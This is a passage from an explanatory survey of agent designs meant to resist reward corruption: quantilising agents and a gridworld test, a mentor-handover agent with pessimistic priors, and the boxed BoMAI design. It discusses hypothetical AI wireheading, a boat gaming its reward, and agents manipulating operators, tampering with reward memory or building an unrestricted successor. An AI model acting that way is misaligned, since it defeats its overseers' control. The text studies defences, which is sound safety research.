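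1 − δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ) · |S|))

The condition concerns true rewards, but the agent sees observed ones, so corruption could make some good states appear to fall below the threshold. The bound still holds because a corrupt state whose good reward looks bad cannot also be one whose bad reward looks good.

A higher threshold makes the honest states more valuable but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the bound becomes

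1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. With 1,000 states and one corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 32 states reach it. The agent gives up about 3% of the reward by settling for 0.968, and can lose another 3% because its chance of picking the corrupt state may be as high as 1 in 32. With 100 states and two corrupt, the bound is 0.26, while both the reward maximiser and the CR agent can lose 0.99 per step in that case.

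The bound is an average over a single random draw. If the agent picks the corrupt state, it stays there forever; otherwise it loses very little. Drawing a new state occasionally would make the outcome less variable but would not raise the average.

### Why a random choice helps

Choosing at random can help because corruption tends to occur in the states a maximiser seeks out, as in the shower and boat race examples. If corrupt states were distributed at random, choosing at random would gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare the remedy to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists and very slow on a few. Programmers often shuffle the list first because someone who knows the method can construct a slow one.

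The six-state example in which the CR agent failed shows the effect. The readings run from 1/6 to 1, and two states may be corrupt. The formula gives a threshold of 0.42, so the quantilising agent picks one of states 3 to 6. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, it collects 13/24 per step on average and has a regret of 0.46, compared with 0.83 for an agent that always picks state 6. If every reading is true, the quantilising agent does worse, because it has a regret of 0.25 and the agent that always picks state 6 has none.

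Ordinary learning algorithms also make random choices, but this randomness does not protect them in the same way. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best and otherwise takes a random one. A softmax agent gives every action some probability but favours those with higher estimated values. Suppose 99 of the robot's 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen. The shower has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while the kitchen's observed and true rewards are both 0.9.

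An ε-greedy robot that acts at random 10% of the time reaches the kitchen on 0.1% of steps. A softmax robot reaches it on less than 1% of steps, because even a completely random action leads there only 1% of the time. Both have a regret of nearly 0.9. A quantilising robot with a threshold of 0.5 draws from two states instead of 100 actions, so it has a 50% chance of choosing the kitchen and an expected regret of 0.45.

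### When the agent has to keep moving

In most environments an agent cannot collect a high reward by standing still. Drawing at random from the policies with the highest observed reward is a poor substitute, because many of those policies may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies in the draw to get their rewards from different states.

They define a state's contribution to a policy as the fraction of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the observed reward. A set of m states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/m. The general agent then

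1. estimates the long-run contributions for every fixed policy;
2. chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supporting some policy at level δ, that together contain as many states as possible;
3. picks a state at random from these sets and follows the policy that its set supports.

If the chosen sets contain k states in total, the regret per step is again at most 1 − δ · (1 − q/k). The proof requires each fixed policy to settle into a pattern of visits that does not depend on its starting state.

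This bound is often weak because travelling between states takes time. Suppose a policy circles through ten states, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. The rewarding state contributes an average of 0.1 per step, so δ can be at most 0.1 for this policy and the bound is at least 0.9. The bound also compares the agent with a policy that collects 1 on every step. If travelling limits every policy to a true reward of 0.1 per step, no agent can have a regret above 0.1, so a bound of 0.9 is useless.

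This agent also could not be run in practice, because on a grid of 25 squares with five actions it would have to evaluate about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies. Everitt and colleagues present it as a theoretical definition and leave a practical version to later work.

They also speculate about their original examples. A boat that gave up the 20% gained by circling in the lagoon could probably choose at random from many winning policies. Wireheading may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case a random choice would probably miss it. A miss seems less likely once an agent controls its sensor, because every place it then visits can show a perfect reading.

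### The 2017 gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The agents could stay put, and each ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives average true reward, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilising agents. The last row, which is not from the experiment, gives the average expected from choosing uniformly at random among the tiles above the threshold.

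| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.67 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |
| Fair draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

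Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goal tiles, but their results varied widely, as expected when each run ends on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

The formula recommends δ = 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. With one goal tile, this threshold gave the worst result of the three, hardly better than softmax. The grid violates the theorem's condition that high rewards are common. For a threshold of 0.8, at least five of the 25 tiles would have to be worth 0.8 or more, and even the version with four goal tiles has one too few.

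That explains why the theorem gives no guarantee here, but not why the result was so poor. Empty tiles have an observed reward of 0.1 and goal tiles 0.9, so thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all admit the same tiles. By definition, the three quantilising agents should behave identically and average 0.45 with one goal tile. Averages of 0.13 and 0.05 over 100 runs are too low to be due to chance. The program probably differed from the definition in a way the paper does not describe, so the one-goal results are of little use for choosing a threshold.

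### Pessimism about anything new

A quantilising agent treats all states above its threshold alike, whereas *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose experience determines when it is careful. The agent plans like AIXI, with a universal prior, except that its hypotheses allow a reward of −L, where L is large, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and, according to its hypotheses, might receive −L.

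At each step the agent calculates V, the discounted average of future rewards that it expects from its best plan. A mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, takes over in two situations:

1. If V is −1 or lower, the mentor chooses the next action.
2. With a small probability that shrinks over time, a randomly chosen mentor acts for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it.

Otherwise the agent follows its best plan. Let p be its probability that all rewards from now on will be −L. Then

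V ≤ 1 · (1 − p) − L · p = 1 − (L + 1) · p

so the mentor takes over whenever p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

New situations raise p because the prior includes hypotheses in which they lead to disaster. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as the robot opening its own reward sensor. For every program that predicts the agent's experience well, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives −L for ever. As with mirrored environments, the evidence so far cannot change the ratio of their weights, which stays at roughly 2^(−K(E)), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that detects whether E has just happened. Once E happens, the second program predicts −L from then on, which lowers V.

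Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent will never cause E before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. The rule also covers repetitions, so a mentor may have to cause E several times before the agent does. If the mentors themselves are short programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and with a large enough L the agent never takes one.

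The guarantee does not depend on knowing which rewards are corrupt. Suppose the mentors never enter the shower. "The robot enters the shower" is a simple event, so with a large enough L the robot will not be the first to go in and will never see the false reading. If a mentor sometimes goes in to clean, entering is no longer new. Staying for an hour may still be new, but the guarantee covers that event only if L is large enough for it too.

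### What the pessimism costs

The agent also has a performance guarantee, measured in observed reward. For any fixed margin, it falls short of the best mentor by more than that margin on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The theorem does not show that the agent earns much true reward.

The constants are large. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof's schedule still has a mentor acting for learning purposes about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. One term in the bound grows with the cube of L. If L is 1,000 and the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that term alone makes the bound uninformative for the first 5 × 10¹⁷ steps. An actual agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

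Interruptions for safety are finite in number. The expected total is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With the same numbers, this is about 7 million steps over the agent's whole life.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several further limitations. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may fail when success requires something no mentor has achieved. It might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over the original may be unable to stop the successor. Like AIXI, the agent is also uncomputable.

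*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens if a learned model replaces the ideal predictor, in a simplified setting where every episode has a fixed length. If the model's probabilities are off by at most b for every plan under consideration, errors in predicted value can be as large as (L + 1) · b. If L is 1,000 and b is 0.001, the estimate of V can be wrong by about 1.

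Designers can raise the threshold by that amount so that the agent hands over to the mentor whenever the ideal agent would. But at b = 0.002 the raised threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible value, so the mentor makes every decision. A larger L makes the ideal agent safer but also harder to learn accurately.

A low average error may also hide a large error in unusual situations, where a handover matters most. If a situation comes up in one training episode in 1,000, the model's error there, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, can be 1,000 times its average over all episodes.

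Suwandi also shows that calling the mentor at the right moments is not enough. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and each of two actions succeeds in a different task and fails in the other. The ideal agent is indifferent and picks the first action by a fixed rule, while a tiny error makes the learned agent pick the second. Neither agent calls the mentor, yet in one of the tasks the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails. Suwandi notes that this does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which concerns the ideal agent.

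### A sealed room

An earlier design removes the agent's opportunity to tamper with the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in observations and rewards. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.

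BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. Its actions can't affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then all of that episode's rewards are fixed, so seizing power outside would not increase them.

This argument works only if BoMAI's model of the world is right about where rewards come from. BoMAI might instead adopt the proximal explanation, as in Cohen's magic-box example, and believe that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. It could then try to trick the operator into having someone alter that cell later.

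Cohen and colleagues use the prior to favour the harmless model. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β below 1 for each extra unit of memory the model needs during an episode. A model that tracks the effects of BoMAI's actions on the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. They assume this holds for every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is that successful programs for ten simulated tasks tended to use larger networks when the task was larger.

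Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. A second proof shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over whole episodes less and less often. Both results concern the long run, and the arguments about earlier behavior are only informal. BoMAI also requires far too much computation to run.

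The room limits what BoMAI can corrupt, but the operator is inside it, so BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error. For example, a team that discovers a faulty answer could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

### What the designers have to know

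Each agent needs something from its designers that it could not learn from its rewards.

| Agent | What designers must supply | What the theorem guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilising agent | A limit on the number of corrupt states, and many good states | Limited regret in true reward, on average | Passes up the best states even when readings are true |
| Golden Handcuffs | Mentors who never cause the catastrophe, and a large enough L | No sufficiently simple event happens before a mentor causes it | Blocks useful novelty |
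| BoMAI | A secure room, and a prior that favours harmless models | Eventually, no incentive to affect the outside world | Useful only for answers an operator can judge |

One objection is that this knowledge is as hard to obtain as an uncorrupted reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a quantilising agent would get its trusted distribution of options, and how anyone would estimate that distribution's error or choose an acceptable risk. In a CRMDP, the trusted distribution gives every state above the threshold an equal chance, so it depends on how the designers divide the world into states. Suppose the shower is the only corrupt state out of 1,000. If the designers split it into 1,000 states by water temperature, about half of all states are corrupt, and the bound rises from 0.06 to 0.91, although nothing in the house has changed.

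Everitt and colleagues accept part of this point. If designers know exactly how observed rewards relate to true ones, they can define a correct reward function and do not need a cautious agent. But knowing the number of corrupt states provides much less information than knowing which states are corrupt, let alone the true reward of each.

How much this helps depends on how the designers get the count. If they checked 3,000 states at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of states were corrupt. But they would then also know the true rewards of those states. In an easy environment, one of these is almost certainly worth more than 0.99, and the agent could simply go there. The count is more useful if it comes from somewhere else, such as tests of the same sensor in robots with other tasks.

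The reply is stronger for mentors because, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, a mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas an overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise every catastrophe. A careful driver can keep a car on the road without knowing how to rate every manoeuvre. However, the mentor has to act safely in whatever situation the agent has created before handing over, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

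A secure room requires the least knowledge of what people value, since engineers can test whether signals escape from it. Cohen and colleagues sketch one with two concrete walls, near-vacuums between the layers, and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure changes. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. Even a perfect room would not prevent the operator inside, who still has to judge the answers, from accepting a convincing wrong one.
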